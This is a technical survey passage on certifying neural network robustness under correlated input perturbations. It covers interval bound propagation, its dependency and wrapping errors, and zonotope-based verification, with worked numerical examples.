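# Certified robustness of neural networks under correlated input perturbations

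## What a robustness certificate proves, and what makes perturbations correlated

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a proof that the network's decision stays the same for every input in a stated set. Researchers began to compute such proofs for image classifiers after several groups reported, from 2013 on, that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. Testing on altered pictures can find such failures, but the network may still misclassify a picture that wasn't tested, whereas a certificate covers every picture in the set.

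The shape of that set strongly affects what one can prove. The usual choice lets each pixel vary independently within a small range. Many real-world disturbances instead change all the pixels together. Dimmer light darkens them all, and tilting the camera rotates them all by the same angle. These perturbations are correlated, meaning that their coordinates cannot vary independently. Proof methods that treat the coordinates as independent must also cover images that could never arise, so they often fail to prove true claims about robustness.

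### The certification problem

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector from the layer before by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. Between layers, every number passes through a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. With two layers the network is

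f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and deeper networks repeat the pattern. A classifier's output is one score per class, and its decision is the class with the highest score.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a network's decision. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) shows a photograph of a giant panda that a standard image network classifies as a goldfish after a faint pattern is added.

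To rule such cases out, one looks at margins. If c is the correct class and k a rival, the margin is f_c(x) − f_k(x), and the decision is correct when every margin is positive. Write S for the input set, that is, all the perturbed inputs that the certificate is to cover. The certification problem is to show that

min over x′ in S, and over k ≠ c, of [ f_c(x′) − f_k(x′) ] > 0.

If the smallest margin in S is positive, no input in S can change the decision. Roth states the condition using the class the network predicts at x instead of the correct class. The difference hardly matters on a labelled test set, but in use nobody knows the correct class, and much of the dispute at the end of this section depends on this.

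Most work takes S to be a box, where |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε with the same ε for every coordinate i. For small colour photographs with values between 0 and 1, a common choice is ε = 2/255, two steps on the usual scale of pixel brightness. One can either fix ε and ask whether the network is robust, or look for the largest ε for which one can prove robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls the first task verification and the second certification, and notes that an exact method for verification could also be used for certification, by repeatedly halving the range of ε.

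### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier, a program that tackles this problem, can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use these definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World* and point out that some existing methods are complete but not sound. A search for adversarial examples that returns "true" when it finds none is complete, because it can't find one if none exist. It isn't sound, because it may miss one that does exist. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound because it never returns "true", but it is useless.

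Practical verifiers keep soundness but give up some completeness. They compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound proves that the network is robust, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the smallest margin may still be positive.

This is why papers report two different accuracies. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves the property on the stated set. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack has done its best. The true robust accuracy lies somewhere between them, and the gap can be enormous. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and evaluated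 them at ε = 2/255:

| Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adversarial examples | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Trained to be certifiable | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The true figure for the certifiable network lies within a range of about three percentage points, but hardly anything is known about the figure for the other network. Its "about 0%" comes from a small trial in which the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. Failing to find a proof in that time is not evidence that the network is fragile.

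The ReLUs make it hard to compute the minimum exactly. Each is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding the smallest margin over a box is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that splits into cases only where it has to, and used it to prove properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. According to Roth, a single input could take several hours even at that size.

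Better engineering helps, but there is a reason to expect no general cure. The problem is NP-hard: a fast algorithm for all its cases would also solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists. Katz and colleagues gave a proof, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in it and repaired them. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether one can set some variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause with the values a, b and c becomes

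1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Adding up m clauses gives m exactly when all of them hold.

Inputs to a network are real numbers, though, so the proof needs a component that excludes values such as 0.4. The original proof's component accepted everything between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. With this change, some input produces the required outputs exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Searching for an input with a non-positive margin is a problem of the same form, and a certificate proves that no such input exists. The problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

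The time needed to verify a network also depends on the number of inputs. A simple method is to list every region on which the network is linear. For d inputs, ℓ layers and n hidden neurons, its running time grows roughly as n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that no method can do essentially better in general, assuming a standard conjecture about how long 3SAT takes. For an ordinary photograph, d is in the thousands, but a correlated perturbation may have far fewer free variables.

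### How coordinates come to depend on one another

The simplest case is a shared parameter, a single quantity that determines the change in many coordinates. If the light changes by b, every pixel changes by b, so x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b for all i (as long as no pixel hits black or white). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The brightness changes up to some limit form a line segment in that 3,072-dimensional space, while the smallest box around the segment has 2³⁰⁷² corners, of which the segment touches two. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes how to check such changes with an ordinary verifier by putting a new layer in front of the network, with one extra input neuron for b, that adds b to every pixel. If the image stays fixed, d falls from 3,072 to 1. This makes the problem smaller, but Froese and colleagues also prove that it becomes hard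 again as the depth grows, even with a single input.

Rotation works the same way, but its formula is less convenient. A pixel's value after a rotation by θ comes from turning its position back by θ and interpolating between the original pixels nearest to that point. Each pixel's value varies with θ in its own way, but all pixels share the same θ. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, put such cases into one form, x′ = g(x, ε₁, …, ε_k), with a range for each of the k parameters. The box is the special case with one parameter per pixel. Even with a single angle, testing every value is impossible because angles are continuous. As they point out, a network that passes at 30° and at 30.00009° could still fail somewhere in between.

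Perturbations to different inputs can also depend on each other. A universal perturbation is one pattern added unchanged to many different images, as a sticker on a camera lens might do. Suppose that the pattern has a single strength u between −1 and 1, that the margin on the first image is 0.5 + u, and that the margin on the second is 0.5 − u. Each image can fail, the first at u = −1 and the second at u = 1, but both cannot fail together, since that would need u ≤ −0.5 and u ≥ 0.5. At least one of the two decisions is therefore always correct, but certifying each image separately cannot prove this. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement (2024)* concludes that the problem needs a verifier that can use the dependence between the perturbed inputs.

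The remaining case is random noise with a covariance, where "correlated" has its statistical meaning. Suppose the noise in each of two neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of about 0.14 if they are independent, but only about 0.045 if their correlation is 0.9, so correlated noise disturbs a network that responds to the contrast between neighbours far less. No bounded set contains every draw of Gaussian noise, but one can certify a region that contains, say, 95% of draws, which gives a guarantee that holds with at least that probability. Randomised smoothing uses noise as part of the classifier, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

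### Putting a correlated set in a box

A verifier that accepts only boxes can still handle a correlated set S if we enclose S in a box B. This is sound because the minimum margin over B is at most the minimum margin over S, so a positive margin on B implies a positive margin on S. The drawback is that B also contains inputs that cannot occur.

A network with two pixels shows how much this can cost. Let its margin be

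0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which is 0.5 minus the difference between the pixels, whichever is brighter. Start from x = (0.5, 0.5) and let the brightness change by up to 0.3. Both pixels move together, their difference stays at zero, and the margin is 0.5 throughout. The enclosing box also contains (0.8, 0.2), where the margin is −0.1. A complete verifier would be no help here. It would correctly report that the property fails on the box, and offer as its counterexample a picture that no change of brightness can produce.

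In practice the loss is large. Using the same verifiers, Mohapatra and colleagues found that certificates computed in the parameters themselves covered ranges about two to three orders of magnitude larger than certificates computed after converting the change into a limit on each pixel. Some methods fall between these two. In *Certified geometric robustness*, a paper on runway detection for landing aircraft, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) bound each pixel above and below by a straight line in the angle θ. If all those lines had zero slope, the bounds would form a box. The sloped bounds follow the rotation more closely than a box does, but they still include some images that no rotation produces.

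### What lies outside a certificate

A certificate covers only a set of inputs around one image, so each image needs its own. A box that lets each pixel change by at most 2/255 doesn't contain a rotation by a few degrees, because rotation may turn a pixel at the edge of an object from nearly black to nearly white. The certificate may also not hold for the network as deployed. Verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, whereas deployed networks round their numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which the hardware adds them. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for exact arithmetic without being sound for the deployed network.

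Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different decision, but doesn't show that the current decision is right. They imagine a worthless classifier that gets a certificate for every input because it always returns the same class with the same confidence. An input that an attacker has already altered may likewise receive a valid certificate for the wrong class.

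They also object that attackers can make changes of a kind the certificate doesn't cover. Rotations typically fall outside it, and changes of another shape may too. If a certificate covers changes of Euclidean length up to r, then by their formula it covers arbitrary changes to all 3,072 values in an image only up to about r/55 per value. They add that attackers can learn where to look from published certificates, and that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other precautions.

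A certificate covers only its stated set of perturbations, so a rotation does not refute a proof about small pixel changes. Cullen and colleagues discuss two related defenses of certificates with limited coverage, that partial protection is still protection and that current methods are for technical users who know the limits. They answer that people outside the field will still read too much into the guarantee.

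There is little left to dispute in the mathematics. Certified accuracy counts only correct decisions, but measuring it requires labels, so the objection about wrong decisions is strongest once a network is in use. The claim that certificates make systems less safe is weaker because it rests largely on a prediction of how users will behave, for which the paper offers little direct evidence. Better methods can partly address the complaint about coverage. If the expected disturbance is a rotation or a change in lighting, a verifier can certify a range of angles or brightness shifts directly, provided it can track how the pixels change together.

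## Interval bound propagation and the growth of its error

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute a lower bound on the margin. It starts from a box around the input and computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron, layer by layer. The method is fast and sound, but its bounds can be very loose. Part of the looseness comes from replacing a correlated input set with a box before the first layer, and the rest arises inside the network.

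### Propagating a centre and a radius

In the version by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, each interval consists of a centre c plus or minus a radius r. An affine layer, which computes Wx + b, turns them into

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The centre passes through the layer like any ordinary input. The radius follows from a worst case. If input j can move by rⱼ, it can move neuron i by |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and in a box all the inputs can move in the worst direction at once. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so one applies it to both ends, and [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. If the true values lie in the box before a layer, they also lie in the box after it, which makes the method sound.

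The two-pixel network from the previous section has the margin 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both pixels start at 0.5 and the radius is 0.3. The two differences have centre 0 and radius 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so IBP bounds each ReLU within [0, 0.6] and the margin within [−0.7, 0.5]. The true minimum of the margin is −0.1 on the box and 0.5 for changes in brightness. Half of the gap between −0.7 and 0.5 comes from using a box as the input set, and the other half comes from how IBP computes bounds on that box.

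An affine layer needs two matrix multiplications, one for the centre and one for the radius, so Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives a count of four evaluations for carrying lower and upper bounds throughout instead of switching to centres and radii. Computing the same set of bounds with linear relaxations, which replace each ReLU with linear lower and upper bounds, takes a number of evaluations proportional to the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with an earlier method based on linear relaxations.

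### Correlation lost at the input

Suppose two pixels x₁ and x₂ have the values 0.5 and 0.4, and a change in brightness adds the same amount s to both, with s between −0.1 and 0.1. Their difference x₁ − x₂ is always 0.1. The smallest box around these inputs lets x₁ range over [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ over [0.3, 0.5], so the difference ranges over [−0.1, 0.3]. A proof that depends on the first pixel being brighter fails over this box, although the change in brightness never reverses their order.

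How much one loses depends on the weights. Consider a neuron that computes Σwᵢxᵢ + b, and let every input shift by the same s, with |s| ≤ δ. The neuron's value changes by sΣwᵢ, so its true radius is δ|Σwᵢ|. On the box the radius is δΣ|wᵢ|. The box therefore overestimates the radius by the factor

Σ|wᵢ| / |Σwᵢ|.

The factor is 1 if all the weights have the same sign, and it has no upper limit, because positive and negative weights can cancel in the denominator. A simple edge detector has a weight of 8 on one pixel and −1 on each of its eight neighbours. Its weights add up to zero, so a uniform change in brightness doesn't affect its output, but its radius on the box is 16δ.

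In a typical case, modeled by n independent normal weights with mean zero and standard deviation σ, |wᵢ| averages σ√(2/π), so Σ|wᵢ| averages nσ√(2/π). The sum Σwᵢ is normal with standard deviation σ√n, so |Σwᵢ| averages σ√n·√(2/π). The average radius on the box is therefore √n times the average true radius, or about 55 times for a neuron connected to a whole CIFAR-10 image. If the inputs respond to the shared parameter s at different rates aᵢ, the same formula holds with aᵢwᵢ in place of wᵢ.

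A limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation also makes the coordinates dependent, since a large change in one reduces how much the others can change. If the length is at most ρ, a neuron with input weights w₁, …, wₙ has a true radius of ρ√(Σwᵢ²). The smallest box containing the set gives a radius of ρΣ|wᵢ|, which can be up to √n times as large. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) attributes the looseness of bound propagation on such sets to the use of this box.

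For brightness, adding the layer from the previous section that adds s to every pixel doesn't by itself tighten the IBP bounds, because IBP computes a separate interval for each pixel after that layer, and these intervals form the same box as before. One first has to multiply the two affine layers together, so that each neuron in the first hidden layer becomes a function of s alone, with slope Σwᵢ. IBP then gives the exact radius δ|Σwᵢ| for that neuron.

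Another remedy is to split the range of s. With three equal parts, each part has a radius of one thirtieth, and x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.1 − 2/30 ≈ 0.03 in every part, which proves that the first pixel stays brighter. The three small boxes lie along the diagonal of the large one and leave out most of the impossible inputs. Splitting the shared parameter s matters because cutting the large box into smaller boxes and checking all of them would still cover every impossible input.

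### The dependency problem

IBP can overestimate the output range even when the input region is a true box. If a variable occurs several times in a calculation, interval arithmetic allows each occurrence to take a different value. The resulting error is called the dependency problem. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) gives the minimal example x − x, with x between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but subtracting the interval [0, 1] from itself gives [−1, 1], as though x could be 0 and 1 at the same time.

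Variables recur throughout a network, because all the neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, illustrate this with a small made-up network that steers an unmanned aircraft. The distance x to an intruder is between 4 and 6, the angle y of its approach is between 1 and 5, and the steering angle is

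ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y).

The task is to prove that the steering angle never exceeds 20. IBP gives [11, 27] for 2x + 3y and [5, 11] for x + y. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [0, 22] for the steering angle, so the proof fails. But the angle cannot reach 22, because that would require 2x + 3y = 27, which happens only at x = 6 and y = 5, and x + y = 5, which happens only at x = 4 and y = 1.

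Wang and colleagues avoid the error by keeping each neuron's value as a formula in x and y for as long as they can. Both sums are positive on the whole box, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the steering angle is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. Each variable now occurs only once, so the interval, [6, 16], is exact. In their experiments, such formulas reduced the error in the output bounds by about 86% compared with plain intervals.

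Both calculations have the same centre, 11, but IBP gives a radius of 11 where the true radius is 5. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, state the general rule for networks without ReLUs. For two layers, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|r, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. In the steering example, x influences the output along two paths, with weights 2 and −1. Its true weight is 2 − 1 = 1, but IBP uses 2 + 1 = 3. For y, the true weight is 3 − 1 = 2, but IBP uses 3 + 1 = 4. With radii of 1 for x and 2 for y, the true output radius is 1 + 4 = 5 and the IBP radius is 3 + 8 = 11.

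Merging the first two layers as above gives every neuron in the first hidden layer an exact interval for a change in brightness, but all these neurons still change with the same s. IBP treats them as independent when it computes the next layer. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the overestimation for each neuron in that layer is again Σ|aⱼwⱼ| / |Σaⱼwⱼ|, where aⱼ here is the rate at which hidden neuron j changes with s. A method therefore has to track the dependence through every layer to keep the benefit of a correlated input set.

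One instance of the problem arises in computing the margin and is easy to remove. The margin is the difference between two scores that depend on the same hidden neurons. Suppose the correct class scores 3h + 1 and its rival 2h, where h is a hidden neuron between 0 and 1. Bounding the scores separately gives the intervals [1, 4] and [0, 2], which only show that the margin is at least −1. Subtracting the formulas first gives a margin of h + 1, which is at least 1. Gowal and colleagues combine the last layer with the margin in this way and report a small but consistent improvement in certified accuracy.

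Merging doesn't work across an unstable neuron, whose input can be negative or positive, because no single linear formula describes its output. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) shows that IBP's intervals for the input and output of such a neuron allow every pair of values in a rectangle, although the true pairs lie on the bent line of the ReLU function inside it. In the two-pixel network, the inputs to the ReLUs are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so at most one of the outputs can be positive. IBP allows both to reach 0.6 at once, which accounts for the drop from −0.1 to −0.7.

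Narrower intervals reduce the error, so one can also split the input box and combine the bounds from the parts. In the steering example, halving the range of y gives [2, 16] for y up to 3 and [6, 20] for y above 3, which proves that the angle never exceeds 20. Wang and colleagues prove that repeated splitting brings the bounds arbitrarily close to the true range. But halving every coordinate of a d-dimensional box produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes, which is too many to check for an image unless the input set has only a few free parameters.

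### The wrapping effect

An affine layer generally stretches and rotates a box into a slanted shape, and IBP then encloses that shape in a new axis-aligned box. The extra space in the new box is called the wrapping effect. Enclosing a set of brightness changes in a box also has this effect, but only once. Inside the network, each layer rotates the previous layer's box, including its extra space, and IBP encloses the result in a still larger box.

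Rotating a square repeatedly shows how the error accumulates. When a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions is rotated by 45°, its corners lie on the axes at a distance of √2 from the origin, so the smallest axis-aligned box that contains it has a half-width of √2. After another 45° rotation, the true set is the original square again, but IBP has rotated the larger box and gives a half-width of 2. After eight rotations, a full turn, every point is back where it started, but IBP gives a half-width of 16.

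*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) pointed to wrapping in neural networks. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) worked out how fast wrapping grows in a simple case. Their network has no ReLUs, and each layer is a random orthogonal matrix of width n. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects the space, so the true set keeps its size and shape.

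Start with a radius of 1 in every coordinate. By the rule r′ = |W|r, the new radius of a neuron is the sum of the absolute values in its row of the matrix. Each row is a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction. The squares of its n entries add up to 1, so an entry has an average square of 1/n. For large n the entries are approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, and their average absolute value is about √(2/(πn)). Adding up n of them gives a new radius of about

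n · √(2/(πn)) = √(2n/π).

For large n this sum varies little from row to row, so the new box has nearly the same radius in every coordinate. The next layer multiplies that radius by the same factor, and after k layers the radius is about (2n/π)^(k/2).

The tight box, meaning the smallest one around the true output set, doesn't grow with depth. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so one could multiply all k matrices together and apply the rule once, which gives a growth factor of √(2n/π) for any number of layers. For n = 100 this factor is about 8. Layer-by-layer propagation through five such layers gives about 32,000, which is roughly 4,000 times too large. Even the tight box describes the output set poorly. Orthogonal matrices preserve the cube's volume, but the tight box has about 10⁹⁰ times that volume.

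Real networks have ReLUs, which slow the growth. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated the average effect at the start of training, when the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. An interval [l, u] is then as likely to occur as its mirror image [−u, −l]. After the ReLU, the widths of these two intervals add to u − l, so on average the ReLU halves the width. A layer with n inputs therefore multiplies the average width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. With a common default initialization, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for the largest layer in their experiments, which had 32,768 inputs. By the same reasoning, ReLUs would reduce the factor for random orthogonal layers of width 100 from about 8 to about 4, but the width would still grow about a thousandfold over five layers.

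An interval may be wide because the true range is wide, so measuring IBP's error requires comparing the two. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the radius of the smallest box containing the true outputs divided by the radius of the IBP box. They prove that in linear networks with random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, which agrees with the orthogonal case. They also give a small ReLU network whose smallest margin on a box is 0.3. IBP returns a lower bound of −0.6, so it can't certify that the margin is positive, although the smallest box around the network's final output would.

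More elaborate methods still suffer from wrapping. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) distinguishes between the precision lost by enclosing a layer's output in a simpler set and the precision lost by approximating the ReLUs over that set. It finds the enclosure loss even in α-CROWN, a leading method based on linear bounds, because α-CROWN also uses boxes for the inputs to the ReLUs. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes the dependency problem as a fundamental issue for a range of methods, of which IBP is the simplest.

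### When intervals are tight

For a single affine layer on a box, IBP gives the exact range of each neuron, because each input occurs only once in the neuron's formula. Applying a ReLU next keeps the range exact. The error enters at the next affine layer, where IBP treats these neurons as though they were independent.

Non-negative weights keep the intervals exact at any depth. No neuron's value then falls when an input rises, so its lower bound is its value at the lower corner of the box and its upper bound is its value at the upper corner. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds on this by using only the absolute values of the weights in each linear layer. This restriction limits what a network can represent, and exact intervals for the scores need not give an exact margin, because IBP may combine the lowest value of one score with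 the highest value of another even when the two rise together.

IBP can be exact even when some weights are negative. For two affine layers, Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every box if and only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have weights of the same sign, ignoring zeros. The steering network fails this test because its paths from x have weights 2 and −1. The condition is strict because, if all the weights are nonzero and the combined matrix W₂W₁ is d × d, one can freely choose only 2d − 1 of its d² signs. For d = 10, this is 19 of 100.

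Random orthogonal matrices are far from meeting this condition, since the signs in one layer are independent of those in the next. Many terms cancel in the product W₂W₁, but their absolute values all add up in |W₂||W₁|. Training a network on its IBP bounds penalises the resulting looseness and coordinates the signs in successive layers, so the growth rate for orthogonal layers doesn't apply to the trained network. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training raises tightness almost to 1, whereas training methods that don't use IBP barely change it.

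The CIFAR-10 results of Gowal and colleagues support the same conclusion. At ε = 8/255, IBP alone gave their trained network a certified accuracy of 31.6%. A solver that needs far more computation, and is exact when it finishes in time, raised this only to 32.0%. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, with 44.1% for IBP and 50.0% for the solver. These figures are weaker evidence than a direct measurement of tightness because a loose bound can still certify an image if it is positive. For ordinarily trained networks, Krukowski and colleagues found that IBP soon gave useless output intervals as the perturbation grew, while affine arithmetic, which tracks linear dependence, still gave informative ones.

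IBP training can tighten the bounds over the input box, but it does not restore the correlation lost when the perturbations were enclosed in that box. For IBP to certify a brightness change of up to 0.1 without splitting the brightness range or merging layers, the network must also withstand independent changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel. That box is more than three times as wide as the one with ε = 8/255, for which the certified accuracy was only 32%.

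## Affine forms and zonotopes

IBP forgets that two neurons depend on the same inputs because it stores only an interval for each. Affine arithmetic stores a formula instead. It writes every value in the network as an affine form,

z = a₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₚeₚ,

where a₀ is the centre and e₁, …, eₚ are noise symbols. A noise symbol is an unknown number between −1 and 1 that stands for one source of uncertainty. The lowest and highest values of z are a₀ − Σ|aᵢ| and a₀ + Σ|aᵢ|, because each symbol can take whichever sign is worse.

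For one value, this gives the same information as an interval. The benefit appears when two forms contain the same symbol. For the two pixels whose brightness shifts together, one symbol covers both, and the difference is exact:

(0.5 + 0.1e₁) − (0.4 + 0.1e₁) = 0.1.

If the pixels varied independently, the second would have its own symbol e₂. The difference would then be 0.1 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂, which ranges over [−0.1, 0.3], the same range that interval arithmetic gives. Affine forms can also represent partial correlation. For example, if the second pixel is 0.4 + 0.08e₁ + 0.02e₂, it shares most of its variation with the first, and the difference is 0.1 + 0.02e₁ − 0.02e₂, which stays within [0.06, 0.14].

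### Zonotopes and affine layers

Several affine forms that share noise symbols describe a set called a zonotope. If the vector c holds their centres and the matrix G holds their coefficients, with one row per value and one column per symbol, the zonotope is the set of all points c + Ge, where e is the vector of symbols, each in [−1, 1]. Each column of G, called a generator, is the direction in which one symbol moves the point. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube, since G projects the cube of all symbol values onto the space of the neurons. In two dimensions, two generators give a parallelogram and three generally give a hexagon.

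An affine layer turns the centre into Wc + b and the generators into WG, without any loss of precision. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extends zonotopes to pairs of inputs and states a strong form of this result. After fixing some of the symbols at any values, the new zonotope still describes exactly the outputs for those values. The layer therefore preserves the dependence on each symbol as well as the overall shape.

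After two affine layers the generators are W₂W₁G. Absolute values are needed only to compute a range, so for a box the radius is exactly |W₂W₁|r instead of the |W₂||W₁|r from IBP. This also removes wrapping. In the example of the square rotated eight times by 45°, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) rotate with it and return to where they started, so the half-width is again 1, whereas IBP gave 16.

A zonotope can represent a correlated input set directly, without a box around it. For a brightness change of up to δ, the centre is the image and G is a single column in which every entry is δ. A box around a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 columns, one for each pixel value. If the contrast may also change, so that x′ᵢ = (1 + g)xᵢ + s with |g| ≤ γ, a second column with entries γxᵢ describes the effect exactly. Brightness plus a little independent noise in each pixel value takes 3,073 columns. In all these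 cases, one can skip the layer merging and range splitting that IBP needed.

Some correlated sets are not zonotopes. A bound on the perturbation's Euclidean norm gives a ball, and rotating an image moves it along a curve in input space. A verifier must first enclose such a set in a zonotope, which requires extra noise symbols for the parts that straight generators do not cover.

### The ReLU step

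If a neuron is always active, ReLU leaves its affine form alone, and if it is always inactive, the form becomes 0. For an unstable neuron, whose input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, an affine form can only approximate the output. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, the 2018 paper that introduced the verifier DeepZ, replace the ReLU by a straight line and put the error into a new noise symbol. With

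λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

the output becomes λz + μ + μe_new.

This is sound because the new symbol covers the error of approximating the ReLU by the line λz + μ. The line from (l, 0) to (u, u) has slope λ, and since the ReLU is convex, it never rises above this line between l and u. The parallel line λz passes through the bend at zero, and the ReLU never falls below it. The vertical distance between the two lines is 2μ, so the line halfway between them, λz + μ, differs from the ReLU by at most μ.

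Take z = 0.1 + 0.3e₁, which ranges over [−0.2, 0.4]. Then λ = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and μ = 0.08/1.2 ≈ 0.067, and the output is

0.133 + 0.2e₁ + 0.067e₂.

The affine form for ReLU(z) has range [−0.133, 0.4], which is wider than the IBP interval [0, 0.4] and includes negative numbers that a ReLU cannot produce. But the affine form gives a tighter bound if the next layer computes ReLU(z) − z. Subtracting the forms gives 0.033 − 0.1e₁ + 0.067e₂, which has range [−0.133, 0.2], while IBP gives [−0.4, 0.6]. The exact range is [0, 0.2].

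The slope controls this trade-off. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound step if the offset and the new symbol are adjusted to match. Slope 0 gives the interval [0, u], represented by a new symbol. The table applies four slopes to the same z. The slope of 0.444 comes from Krukowski and colleagues, whose version of affine arithmetic gives a slope of (u/(u − l))², the square of DeepZ's.

| Slope | Affine form of ReLU(z) | Range of ReLU(z) | Range of ReLU(z) − z |
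|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (interval) | 0.2 + 0.2e₂ | [0, 0.4] | [−0.4, 0.6] |
| 0.444 (Krukowski and colleagues) | 0.156 + 0.133e₁ + 0.111e₂ | [−0.089, 0.4] | [−0.222, 0.333] |
| 0.667 (DeepZ) | 0.133 + 0.2e₁ + 0.067e₂ | [−0.133, 0.4] | [−0.133, 0.2] |
| 1 | 0.2 + 0.3e₁ + 0.1e₂ | [−0.2, 0.6] | [0, 0.2] |
| True range | | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.2] |

Slope 1 is exact for the difference but the worst of the four for the neuron alone. The best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron, and a verifier that works forward layer by layer has not reached those layers when it chooses the slope. Singh and colleagues choose the slope for each neuron separately. They prove that λ = u/(u − l) minimises the area of the parallelogram that the possible outputs fill when plotted against z. That area is −ul, or 0.08 here, compared with 0.24 for the interval's rectangle. The smallest convex set around the bent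 line is a triangle with area 0.04, but a zonotope cannot be a triangle because it is always symmetric about its centre. Minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope would take account of the other neurons, but Singh and colleagues judge that this would require too much computation.

The two-pixel network, with margin 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows how much a shared symbol can recover. For a change in brightness, affine forms give the exact margin, 0.5. Now let the pixels vary independently by 0.3. The difference x₁ − x₂ is 0.3e₁ − 0.3e₂, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.15, and the two ReLUs become

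0.15 + 0.15e₁ − 0.15e₂ + 0.15e₃ and 0.15 − 0.15e₁ + 0.15e₂ + 0.15e₄.

When we add them, the e₁ and e₂ terms cancel, and the margin is 0.2 − 0.15e₃ − 0.15e₄, which is at least −0.1. This is the true minimum on the box, whereas IBP gave a lower bound of −0.7.

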